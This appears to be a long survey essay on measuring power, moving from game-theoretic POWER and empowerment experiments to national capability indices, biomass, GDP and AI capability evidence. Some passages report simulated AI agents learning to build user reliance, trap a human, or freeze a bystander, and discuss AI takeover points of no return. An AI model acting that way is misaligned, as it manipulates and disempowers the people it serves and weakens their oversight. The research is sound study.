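Stavrianos proves a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. One player can then gain only if another loses. The proof goes as follows:

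1. Whatever a player's goal is, the best reply to the others' strategies does at least as well as the player's actual strategy.
2. Each player's POWER is therefore at least as large as the reward that player actually expects.
3. The players' actual rewards add up to the constant, so their POWERs add up to at least the constant.
4. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making a best reply for every goal they might have. This is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

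In matching pennies, Ada and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ada wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Ada if they don't, so their payoffs always sum to the constant 0.

| Strategies | Ada's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ada always shows heads, Ben tosses his coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both toss their coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both always show heads, Ada wins every round, but Ben could win every round by switching to tails. Their total POWER of 2 counts Ben's mistake twice, because Ada benefits from it and Ben could benefit by correcting it. If Ben starts tossing his coin, his own POWER stays at 1 but Ada's falls to 0, since she can no longer predict his choice. If Ada also tosses hers, the total falls to 0.

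Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players improve, because they stop making mistakes that others could exploit. One reader found this obvious, but Turner replied that he had at first expected total POWER to be constant however well people played, and that the theorem had surprised him.

The theorem applies only if rewards add up to the same total for every combination of goals that can occur, which is a stricter condition than it might seem. If Ada's goal changed while Ben's stayed the same, her reward for some outcome would change and his wouldn't, so the total would change. Their goals can therefore vary only if they vary together, with Ben always wanting the opposite of what Ada wants. This fits sworn enemies better than most rivals, who want some of the same things for unrelated reasons.

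When people want the same thing, better play can increase everyone's POWER. Suppose Ada and Ben each get 1 if they go to the same one of two cafés and 0 otherwise. Each has a POWER of 1/2 if both choose at random, and 1 if they agree on a café. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats identical-reward and constant-sum games as the two extremes of a more general relationship between how well the players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

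A more serious problem for comparing agents is that, as with single-agent POWER, each player's power is calculated as if that player would play perfectly. Stavrianos notes that two chess beginners can both have the power to win, because the best reply to either one's play would easily beat it. Even a grandmaster makes some mistakes, so a novice may also have the power to win a game that the grandmaster is almost certain to win. Improving your strategy can change other players' POWER but not your own, so POWER is a poor measure of skill.

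### What an agent can guarantee

Before settling on fixed strategies, Turner considered scoring an agent by what it could get if everyone else tried to stop it, but decided that this wasn't quite right. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a measure of this kind for a person whose AI adviser can only send messages. The person's power for a given goal is the most they can guarantee, whatever the adviser recommends:

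guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of min over the adviser's messages of the value the person gets

This gives a separate value for each goal, so it doesn't require choosing a distribution over goals. Oberman connects taking the minimum to the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a person with a kind master is still unfree. Taking the minimum also resembles the earlier test of imagining the pampered dog with a hostile owner.

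Suppose a driver follows a navigation app 30% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment. At the next junction, the correct turn is worth 1 and every other turn is worth 0. If the driver knows the correct turn, they can guarantee an expected value of 0.7, because at worst the app sends them the wrong way whenever they follow it. If they start following the app 60% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.4, even if the app has never given them a bad direction.

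Oberman proves that more reliance never raises the guarantee for any goal, as long as the adviser could recommend anything the person might have done anyway. An adviser with more influence can then do everything an adviser with less could, because it can use the extra influence to recommend what the person would have done anyway.

Reliance can also grow because the adviser encourages it. In one worked example, an adviser is rewarded for approval in each round. Its best strategy never builds up reliance in a session of 15 rounds, but does in a session of 16. A measurement made when someone first starts using an adviser could therefore soon be out of date.

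The model leaves out people who learn from advice. A driver told to leave the motorway might guess there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, which could increase what they can guarantee. Oberman measures the adviser's power differently from the person's, by how far the adviser can move events from what would have happened without it. This choice makes sense for studying how people lose power, but comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether the person or the adviser has more.

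### Experiments on small grids

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, the last of a series of three posts, report early experiments with a simulated human and a simulated AI system. They assume that the AI system learns so much faster that the human appears to stand still. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a goal for each agent at random. A goal assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions.
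2. Train the human to pursue its goal while the AI system moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's strategy, and train the AI system to pursue its own goal against it.
4. Calculate how well each agent does from each starting position, and average over many pairs of goals.

The smallest experiment used a 3 by 3 grid. Each agent could be in any of the nine squares, including the one the other occupied, which gave 81 joint states. When the two agents always had the same goal, the order of the 81 states by POWER was the same for both. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI system was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914). An agent in the centre has more choice of where to go, and the human benefited more from the AI system's choices than from its own.

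When the agents' goals were independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The human now did worse when the AI system had more options. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

Agents with unrelated goals got in each other's way, even though they could pass through one another, because each agent's reward depended on both positions. For example, the human might want to be in the top left corner with the AI system at the bottom, and would lose out if the AI system moved elsewhere to pursue its own goal. Some of the conflict therefore comes from how the experiment assigns goals. Many real goals don't depend on another agent's position.

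The third post uses a larger maze with 31 open squares, and so 961 joint states. Harris and simonsdsuo also tried a rule against sharing a square, which left 930. With independent goals, the correlations between the agents' POWERs were:

| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

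The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents because neither wanted to be next to the other and have its path blocked. It increased conflict between far-sighted agents because the AI system could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI system's POWER was highest in exactly the positions where it could do this. The advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate γ rose above about 0.9, which suggests that a test with a short planning horizon could miss an important source of power.

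A correlation doesn't show which agent is stronger, though, or how much POWER either one loses. In one pair of positions in the maze, without the rule, the human's POWER fell only from 0.680 to 0.653 when the AI system moved from a corridor to a junction. A better sign of dominance is how much each agent's POWER depends on the other's position. When they could share squares, the human's POWER depended on where the AI system was, but the AI system's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, because the AI system could exploit the human's fixed strategy from almost anywhere.

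This advantage follows from the set-up. The human learns without the AI system as an opponent and never gets to adapt, so its score measures how well its earlier behaviour works once the AI system is present, not what it could achieve. Harris and simonsdsuo accept that the method suits a vast gap in learning speed but would give a highly distorted picture of two roughly equal chess players. They also say their conclusions are based on examples, not a systematic study. The experiments show that agents with independent goals can end up competing, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

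### How much one agent could harm another

Workers on an assembly line produce more than they would separately, but any one of them can stop the whole line. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train AI agents to avoid giving each other this much power. They define one-step adversarial power as the loss that agent *j* could cause agent *i* by turning against it for a single step:

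power of *j* over *i* = *i*'s expected reward if everyone acts as planned − *i*'s expected reward if *j* does its worst for one step

In the Attack-Defense game, each player chooses X, Y or Z. If you play X, you get 3, unless the other player plays Z, in which case you get 0. If you play Y, you get 2 whatever the other player does. When both intend to play X, each has a power of 3 over the other. Switching to Y lowers your payoff from 3 to 2 but reduces the other player's power over you to 0.

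The choice between X and Y depends on how much weight, λ, you give to the other player's power. X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better if λ is above 1/3. In this game λ works like the probability that the other player turns hostile, so Y, the safer option, is better if you think the chance of an attack is more than one in three.

The measure excludes harm that *j* can't affect. In another of the paper's examples, a player loses 8, 9 or 10 depending only on their own choice, so the other player has no power over them, however bad the result.

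This is reasonable, but oddly, if *j* is already doing its worst, its power over *i* is 0, because turning hostile would make no difference. A kind jailer would therefore have much more power over a prisoner than a tyrant who already treats the prisoner as badly as possible. The measure works well as a warning about a partner who currently cooperates, which is what Li and Dennis needed, but not as a general measure of power-over. Because it allows only one step, it also misses slower harm, such as gradually buying up a rival's suppliers.

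We can avoid the problem with the tyrant by comparing the best and worst that one agent could do to another. De Luca (2024) does something similar in *A mathematical theory of power*, varying A's attitude to B from complete hostility (−1) to complete sympathy (1) and adding up the changes in B's welfare. In an example called the Lutheran Game, God decides whether a man is saved, which is worth 100 to him, or damned, which is worth −100. An indifferent God gives him 0 on average. Any sympathy raises this by 100 and any hostility lowers it by 100, so the total is 200. Dividing by the difference between his best and worst outcomes, also 200, gives 1, the score for total power over someone.

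*Mapping Power Relations* (2025) likewise compares what happens to one player when another switches from helping to harming, but averages over everyone else's preferences. A player who alone determines another's welfare scores 1, and in voting games a local version of the measure shows whether a voter is decisive, given how the others vote. These measures give the tyrant and the kind jailer the same score if they have the same options, as they should. But they measure only power over someone's welfare, so a hermit who could move a mountain without affecting anyone would score 0.

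### Separating skill from goals and position

Multi-agent POWER counts moves toward a novice's power even if the novice would never find them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to measure the missing factor, an agent's individual capability. The paper studies situations in which people (principals) delegate decisions to machines (agents) that then interact with one another. It measures an agent's individual capability by where its result falls on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst result the agent could get given what the others do, and 1 is the best.

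In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, with a payoff of 6, and a beachfront road, with a payoff of 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 at the beach. When the other car is on the autobahn, a car can get 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beachfront road. A car that tosses a coin gets 2.5 on average, so its capability is 0.5.

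Alignment separately measures how similar the car's preferences are to its passenger's. Suppose the passenger wants to see the sea. A car that takes the autobahn because it prefers speed has an alignment problem, while one that wants to please the passenger but calculates the wrong route has a capability problem. The difference matters for the passenger's power because a badly aligned car may take them even further from what they want if it becomes more capable.

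This definition of capability also separates skill from position. A prisoner who makes the best possible choices in a cell has a capability of 1 but little strategic power, because even the best available result is poor. In the chess example, a novice has high POWER against the grandmaster but a capability near 0, while the grandmaster scores high on both. Reporting both POWER and capability is therefore more informative than reporting either alone.

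Capable agents can still get a poor result as a group, so a group's power can be much less than its members' abilities suggest. Whatever the other car does, each car does better on the autobahn, so two fully capable cars both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beachfront road, it would get 2 and the other would get 6, an average of 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games almost the whole possible range of welfare can be lost in this way, even if every agent is perfectly capable and shares its principal's goals. They therefore also measure how well the agents' goals match and how well the agents cooperate.

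Capability is hard to observe in practice. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability from samples of outcomes and payoffs. To judge whether an agent did well, an observer has to know what else it could have achieved, and an agent that always plays the same way may never reveal this.

### Helping one person at another's expense

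Some researchers have proposed that AI assistants should increase a person's empowerment, since this would help the person without the assistant having to guess their goals. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens when a bystander is also present, using small grids that contained an assistant, the user it was meant to help, and the bystander. The user and the bystander were not competing, because each could reach the goal without stopping the other.

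In one grid, the user started trapped behind a box. The assistant learned to push the box aside, which freed the user but blocked the corridor the bystander needed. Stepping out of the way and leaving the box where it was would have helped the user just as much. But the assistant's objective took no account of the bystander, so it did not favor the harmless solution or reward pulling the box back afterwards.

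Yang and colleagues measured the user's options in four ways, including a simple count of the places the user could reach, and found the same harm with each measure in all four of their example grids. When they gave a different assistant the ability to freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so, and did so more often as training went on.

Moving the goals around produced 110 versions of one grid. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant couldn't use the box to block it.

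Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective mostly solved the problem. In the 106 grids, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user got significantly less reward than before. An assistant that maximizes the sum of two people's empowerment could also take 1 bit from one person to give 2 to the other, although that did not happen here.

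These grids all had a narrow corridor, and Yang and colleagues say that the harm doesn't occur in every layout, so the figure of 106 out of 110 doesn't show how often it would happen in homes or hospitals. The experiments do show that one agent can lose power even if nobody wants to take it and no goals conflict, as long as both agents depend on something only one can use at a time. A conflict test based only on opposing wants would miss such cases.

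### Threats, commitment, bargaining and hidden information

None of these measures deals well with threats. In the games that Stavrianos analyses, everybody acts once, at the same time, so nobody can wait to see whether a demand has been met. De Luca's measure does include the ability to reward and punish, which makes promises and threats possible. But a threat is useful only if the other side has something to give. In the Lutheran Game, God has total power over the man but nothing to gain by threatening him, since the man has no choices to make. De Luca can't predict in general when people will give in, because some resist after being punished.

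Commitment is even harder to handle, because an agent can gain by giving up options. In Chicken, where the first driver to swerve loses, a driver who has visibly torn out the steering wheel has 0 bits of empowerment but will usually win. Partly for this reason, Sourbut and colleagues chose not to measure capability by the number of strategies an agent has.

Multi-agent POWER gives the right scores once somebody has won. Suppose Ada and Ben are playing Chicken. The winner gets 1, the driver who swerves gets −1, and each gets −10 if they crash. If Ada goes straight and Ben swerves, her POWER is 1 and his is −1. If Ben goes straight and Ada swerves, which is also an equilibrium, the scores are reversed. We can't use the measure to predict which of them will manage to commit first. Turner called this an intriguing problem but left it out of the project, which was about competition for resources.

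Bargaining raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ada and Ben each demand a share of £100. They get what they demand if the total is no more than £100, and nothing otherwise. If Ada demands £90 and Ben demands £10, neither can do better by changing only their own demand, so with money as the reward their POWERs are 90 and 10. An even split is just as stable and gives them POWERs of 50 each. Which division they reach may depend on how much each would be hurt by going without a deal. Harsanyi's measure would include that harm, but the POWER formula doesn't.

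Finally, real agents often don't know what others want or can do. Stavrianos's version of POWER allows players to be unsure of each other's goals, but assumes they all know the probabilities. In the grid experiments, the AI system trains against the human's exact strategy, while the human doesn't anticipate the AI system at all. Agents in either setup have little room to bluff about their strength. Hidden information could also create conflict between agents with the same goal. Two builders who want the same house, but can't tell whether they agree, might each hoard bricks and lock up their tools in case the other ruins the house.

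## Using resources and output as indicators of power

Researchers can calculate an agent's empowerment or POWER in a maze with 31 open squares, but nobody can write down the model needed to do the same for France. People who compare real agents therefore count what each one has or produces. Morriss was right that resources are not power, but an indicator can still be useful if it rises and falls with power.

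### The national capability index

Scholars of international relations have counted states' resources for decades, mostly to explain wars. Their standard tool is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), published by the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on conflicts between states. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. A state's score is its average share of the world total:

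CINC = (sum of the state's six world shares) / 6

Suppose the world contains only two states, Marl, which is populous and poor, and Tarn, which is smaller and richer.

| | Marl | Tarn | Marl's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 240 million | 60 million | 0.80 |
| Urban population | 60 million | 40 million | 0.60 |
| Military personnel | 1.6 million | 0.4 million | 0.80 |
| Military spending | $20 billion | $30 billion | 0.40 |
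| Energy use (coal equivalent) | 120 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes | 0.60 |
| Iron and steel | 15 million tonnes | 15 million tonnes | 0.50 |

Marl's shares add up to 3.7, so it scores 0.62 and Tarn scores 0.38. To score 1, a state would need all the world's people, soldiers, steel and so on. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, part of the documentation for the statistics package peacesciencer.

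Three of the index's six components count people, and nothing in the formula justifies weighting all six equally. What the components indicate also changes over time. Steel production was a good sign of military potential in the age of railways and battleships, but it is a poor guide to who can make guided missiles. Correlates of War itself warns that each component has peculiarities that limit comparisons over time. An error in one component can also greatly distort a country's score. An early version of the data gave Russia about 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million, and correcting that typing mistake cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

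### Net resources

The index ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such mistakes are systematic, because gross indicators exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. These indicators do not subtract what a country spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, and only the remainder is available for use against anyone else.

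Ideally, an analyst would subtract each country's liabilities from its assets, but a review reposted by Diplomatizzando notes that the data don't exist for enough countries and years. Beckley therefore uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a proxy. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* credits the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that income per person is meant to stand in for how efficiently a state turns its wealth into military strength.

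A related measure, surplus domestic product, subtracts only the cost of keeping the population alive from GDP. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, credits it to Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020). If Marl and Tarn each have a GDP of $600 billion and subsistence costs $1,000 per person, the measures compare as follows.

| | Marl | Tarn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.62 | 0.38 | Marl leads by 1.6 to 1 |
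| GDP | $600 billion | $600 billion | Tie |
| Surplus domestic product | $360 billion | $540 billion | Tarn leads by 1.5 to 1 |
| GDP (billions) × GDP per person (thousands) | 1,500 | 6,000 | Tarn leads by 4 to 1 |

Nineteenth-century China shows the appeal of Beckley's approach. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, although Britain had recently beaten China in two wars. Income per person was about six times higher in Britain, so Beckley's proxy puts Britain ahead by about three to one. But on Maddison's figures for 1820, only two decades before the first defeat, the proxy still puts China ahead by about two to one. The Chinese government therefore perhaps could not have used it to anticipate that defeat in time.

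The proxy also equals GDP squared divided by population, so if a country annexes a small province whose income per person is less than half the national average, its score falls. This may be right if the province costs more to govern than it produces, but the score falls even if it doesn't. Squaring GDP also magnifies errors in it. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% in 2014 when statisticians revised how they calculated it. Nobody thought Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but its score on Beckley's proxy would have risen 3.6-fold.

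The choice of prices matters just as much. On World Bank figures for 2024, the proxy puts the United States ahead of China by about ten to one at market exchange rates, but by only 2.4 to one after adjusting for China's lower prices. Market rates are more relevant when China buys foreign oil or aircraft, while local prices are more relevant when it pays its soldiers and shipbuilders. A country that doubles its GDP without adding people quadruples its score, so a large lead can shrink quickly. The Strategy Bridge uses Beckley's measure to dispute his conclusion about China.

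The political science blog Duck of Minerva objected to an earlier version of Beckley's argument on the grounds that low incomes can make it cheaper to develop, build and field armed forces. It also pointed out that China's middle class, at roughly 250 million people, was not much smaller than the whole American population. It is hard to see why having several hundred million poorer people as well should cancel out what that middle class can do. Feeding and policing them does cost money, but subtracting that cost directly, as surplus domestic product tries to do, seems better than dividing by the whole population.

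### How well the measures pick winners

Beckley found that net resources predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators did. This is evidence for subtracting costs. But great powers are a small and unusual group, and a measure that works for them may not work for a dispute between smaller states, such as one between Peru and Ecuador.

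*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested how well the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes in general. The ratio was barely better than random guessing, so the ratio of 0.62 for Marl against Tarn is not a reliable estimate of Marl's chance of winning.

Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to predict outcomes from the same underlying data. The resulting score was about ten times better than the capability ratio's, though the gain may still be modest because the ratio improved predictions very little. The result shows that much of the problem lies in how the index combines its components. An average treats an extra million city dwellers as equally useful in every dispute, while a more flexible model can learn that soldiers matter more in some combinations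 than in others. Many disputes also end without a winner, and a single ratio represents the chance of a stalemate poorly.

This appears to conflict with *The Balance of Power and War*, which reports that all these measures correlate strongly and that switching between them rarely makes a massive difference. Both can be true, because almost any measure ranks the United States above Tuvalu, and pairs like that produce a high correlation across all states. A forecast of a particular dispute may depend on much smaller differences, on which the measures disagree.

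Military spending seems more relevant to war than population does, but it is also a flawed measure of power. The United States spends more than a hundred times as much on its military as Iran does, and Fix (2026), in *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might*, takes the US failure to achieve Donald Trump's objectives in its war with Iran as a sign that spending is a misleading measure of might. One war is weak evidence for this, because a strong state can also fail when its aims are unrealistic or it isn't willing to make the necessary sacrifices. Kitchen argues more convincingly that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise spending without adding any ability to fight, and that this year's budget leaves out the weapons a country bought in earlier years.

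Kitchen's main objection to any national total is that states can't easily convert one kind of resource into another, and that no common unit exists for comparing a navy with a central position in world banking. It is therefore better to assess power separately in each domain, meaning each aspect of other states' behaviour that a government wants to affect. The analyst also has to decide what counts as an advantage in each domain. In grain production, coming second may be nearly as good as coming first, but it may be worth very little in a market where everybody uses the leader's payment system.

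This is a strong objection to ranking states that have different strengths, but not to ranking a state first if it leads in every domain.

### Biomass and movement

Bacteria don't use money or steel, so comparisons between species often start with biomass, the weight of living things. Biologists usually count only the carbon, because water content varies widely between organisms.

| | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Compared with humans |
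|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times as much |
| Bacteria and archaea | 30–77 | 500–1,300 times as much |
| Domesticated mammals, mostly livestock | 0.095 | 1.6 times as much |
| Humans | 0.06 | – |
| Ants | 0.012 | a fifth as much |
| Wild mammals, including whales | 0.009 | about a seventh as much |

The figure for plants and the higher figure for bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) come from a 2018 census of life by Bar-On and colleagues. The lower figure for bacteria and archaea assumes that carbon makes up 15% of their live weight, which *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) gives as 200 billion tonnes. The mammal figures apply the same percentage to live weights that Greenspoon and colleagues published in 2023. The ant figure is from Schultheiss and colleagues, whose 2022 count of 20 quadrillion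 ants appears at the start.

These estimates are rough. *The sizes of life*, which sorts the world's biomass by body size, reports an uncertainty that spans about two orders of magnitude for organisms lighter than about 10 grams, so ants could outweigh humans.

Plants rank first by biomass largely because of trees, which contain about 315 billion tonnes of carbon according to *The Woody Planet*. Most of that is dead wood. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living, which would leave 45 billion tonnes in living tissue. Bacteria may well rank first if only living tissue is counted, as they do in any count of individuals. Humans rank below cattle and far from the top on either measure of biomass.

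Biomass is a flawed indicator of power because the weight of cattle, for example, reflects farmers' power rather than the cattle's own. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* describes an estimate that large land mammals, including people and livestock, contain about 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 0.04 billion before the extinctions of the last ice age. The paper questions the 0.04 billion figure, arguing that wild herbivores used to be more numerous than people assume. Wild species now make up only about 6% of total mammal biomass, mostly because people chose to raise other animals and use the land for other purposes.

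Humans rank first by movement instead of weight. The 2025 movement study multiplies each group's mass by the distance it travels. People move themselves about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, while the total for bacteria and their relatives is much less than 50 billion. Passenger cars add about 40,000 billion, roughly as much as all life on Earth, and international shipping adds more than 100,000 billion.

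Dividing movement by weight gives a conversion rate, which is how much of an outcome an agent gets from each unit of a resource. A tonne of people travels about 10,000 kilometres a year, and a tonne of bacteria less than a quarter of a kilometre. The human rate is at least 40,000 times higher, which more than makes up for the bacteria's greater total weight. Most of the difference comes from people's ability to use engines and fuel.

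But movement happens to suit humans, and bacteria would do better if the measure were which chemicals each can digest or how deep in rock each can live. The better reason for ranking humans higher is their general-purpose power. A shipping company can send its ships to another continent next month, while a tonne of soil bacteria cannot decide to do anything together.

### The share of plant growth that humans take

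Plant growth is a fairer indicator for comparing species, because nearly all animals and many microbes depend on it. Ecologists measure the human share as the human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP. It includes the growth people harvest or burn and the growth lost when they convert land to other uses. For example, wild vegetation on a field would grow 10 tonnes a year, but the crop that replaced it grows 7, of which the farmer harvests 4. People have appropriated 7 tonnes, the 4 they harvest plus the 3 that no longer grow.

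Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the share of potential plant growth on land that people take rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Richardson and colleagues (2023), using a different baseline, put it at 30% in 2020. No other large animal takes nearly as much. But microbes and fungi break down most of what plants grow, so they would rank first by consumption alone. Human consumption is better evidence of power because people can redirect it, for example by planting maize instead of wheat.

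Some of the 30% is damage that people didn't want, though. Everything that would have grown on a piece of fertile land counts as appropriated, whether people chose to build a car park there or ruined the field through bad farming.

The conversion rate also changes over time. Between 1910 and 2005, HANPP roughly doubled and economic output rose 17-fold, so people produced about eight times as much per tonne of plant growth they appropriated. An observer who tracked only HANPP would have missed most of the increase in what people could do.

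### Whether GDP shows when control shifts

Economic output is closer to what people can achieve than land or plant growth is, but Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that it is a poor way to tell when power is passing from one group to another. He was responding to people who date the arrival of transformative AI by when it speeds up world economic growth. He argued that a more important date is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. That point could come before growth accelerates, because an AI system might be very good at research, persuasion or strategy before most businesses have had time to use it.

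The conquest of Mexico fits this argument. The Spanish captured the Aztec capital in 1521, centuries before industrial growth made Europe rich, so nobody could have dated that shift in power from a graph of world output.

Christiano had earlier argued that there would probably be a visible economic warning. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system capable of transforming the world in a year, somebody will probably build a slightly weaker one, and people will use it to make money. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

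This is a good reply if developers sell their weaker systems and customers adopt them quickly. It is less convincing if a developer keeps its best systems for its own research, or if regulation and old habits delay adoption. It also doesn't show when control shifts, because the point of no return could come early in those four years or before them.

GDP can also understate a technical change that has already happened. Wentworth argues that growth figures mostly reflect the goods whose production changed least, because a good that becomes very cheap gets little weight. Suppose a town spends $99 on bread and $1 on computing. Computing then becomes a thousand times cheaper, and the town buys a thousand times as much of it for the same dollar. Output has grown by 1% at the new prices but is eleven times as large at the old ones. A statistical office that updated its prices continually would report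 growth of about 7%. None of these figures measures whether the extra computing lets anyone defeat a rival.

Long contests often depend on production, which GDP measures. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies eventually built far more ships, aircraft and tanks than their enemies. GDP is therefore more useful for judging who can sustain an effort over years than for predicting when a small group with an unusual advantage will take control.

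### From a count to a comparison

A comparison based on resources could proceed as follows:

1. Choose resources that both agents can use, or add up separately what each could achieve with resources that only one can use.
2. Subtract upkeep, meaning what each agent needs just to keep going.
3. Subtract what its members spend on fighting or guarding against one another.
4. Estimate how much of each relevant outcome the agent can get from what remains.
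5. Check the resulting ranking against contests whose results are known.

After paying for subsistence, Marl has $360 billion left and Tarn has $540 billion. If Marl then spends $60 billion on police and repairing damage from a rebellion, and Tarn spends $40 billion on police, Marl has $300 billion left and Tarn has $500 billion.

The conversion rate depends on what the two states want to buy. If wages in Marl are a quarter of those in Tarn, Marl can pay 2.4 times as many soldiers as Tarn. But both states pay the same price for imported aircraft, so Tarn can buy about 1.7 times as many as Marl. Marl may be stronger in an invasion across their shared border, and Tarn in a war fought mostly from the air. Duck of Minerva's point about cheap forces and Beckley's about the cost of a large population are both correct here, and they apply to different steps of the calculation.

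The same subtraction helps explain the difference in power between humans and ants. A colony uses nearly all the food it collects to feed its workers and raise its young. A rich country spends around a tenth of its income on food, which leaves plenty for other projects, such as building roads, including over ants' nests.

The final check must use contests that weren't used to choose the weights, because an analyst who tries enough formulas on the same hundred wars will find one that fits them well by chance. Even an indicator whose fit isn't due to chance can become outdated, as steel did. People may also start trying to raise the indicator itself. Kitchen gives the example of the Vietnam War, when Robert McNamara's Defense Department used enemy body counts as a key measure of performance. This gave commanders a reason to report more bodies, whether or not the United States was any closer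 to deciding who would govern South Vietnam.

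## Applying the tests to humans and AI systems

Scholars can check a measure of state power against two hundred wars, but there have been very few open contests between people and AI systems. As of late 2026, most of the evidence about AI concerns how well it does tasks that people set, which is evidence of capability. Evidence of power would come from cases where people and an AI system pursued conflicting goals and one side prevailed.

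"AI" can also refer to very different agents. A single model answering a question, a fleet of agents working on a company's projects, and the company's staff together with that fleet may all use the same software. At present, the staff and fleet together are much more powerful than the single model, because the staff control the computers and can retrain the model or switch it off.

### What AI systems can do

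Weinstein-Raun listed forecasting among the skills of strategically superhuman agents, those better than the best human groups at real-world strategic action. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built around language models. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. That figure implies a wide margin of error, and a true lead of about six points for either team would fit the data. The bots have clearly made up most of the gap, but the result is too imprecise to show which team is better.

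People took the top four places when Wilson ranked the professionals and bots individually. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a large number of AI systems isn't necessarily better than a few good ones.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, coming first, second and fifth in September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that a developer of one forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. Luck may have helped, since this was the sixth-best return in the market's history. But even if his AI system chose every bet, the winnings add to his power, not the system's, because he decides how to spend them.

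AI research is another important skill, since whoever is good at it can produce more capable AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model or human expert described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out, so differences in programming skill didn't matter. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. On average across the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40.

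The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would do against an expert using Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The first trend is relevant to how soon AI could speed up research, while the second is more relevant to whether AI can produce results that people can't.

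These tasks were deliberately easy to check, and AI systems do worse when success is a matter of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors rejected both attempts. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, which suggests they would also have used greater resources poorly. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the human authors may have preferred their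 own approach to the same question.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates were 79% for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

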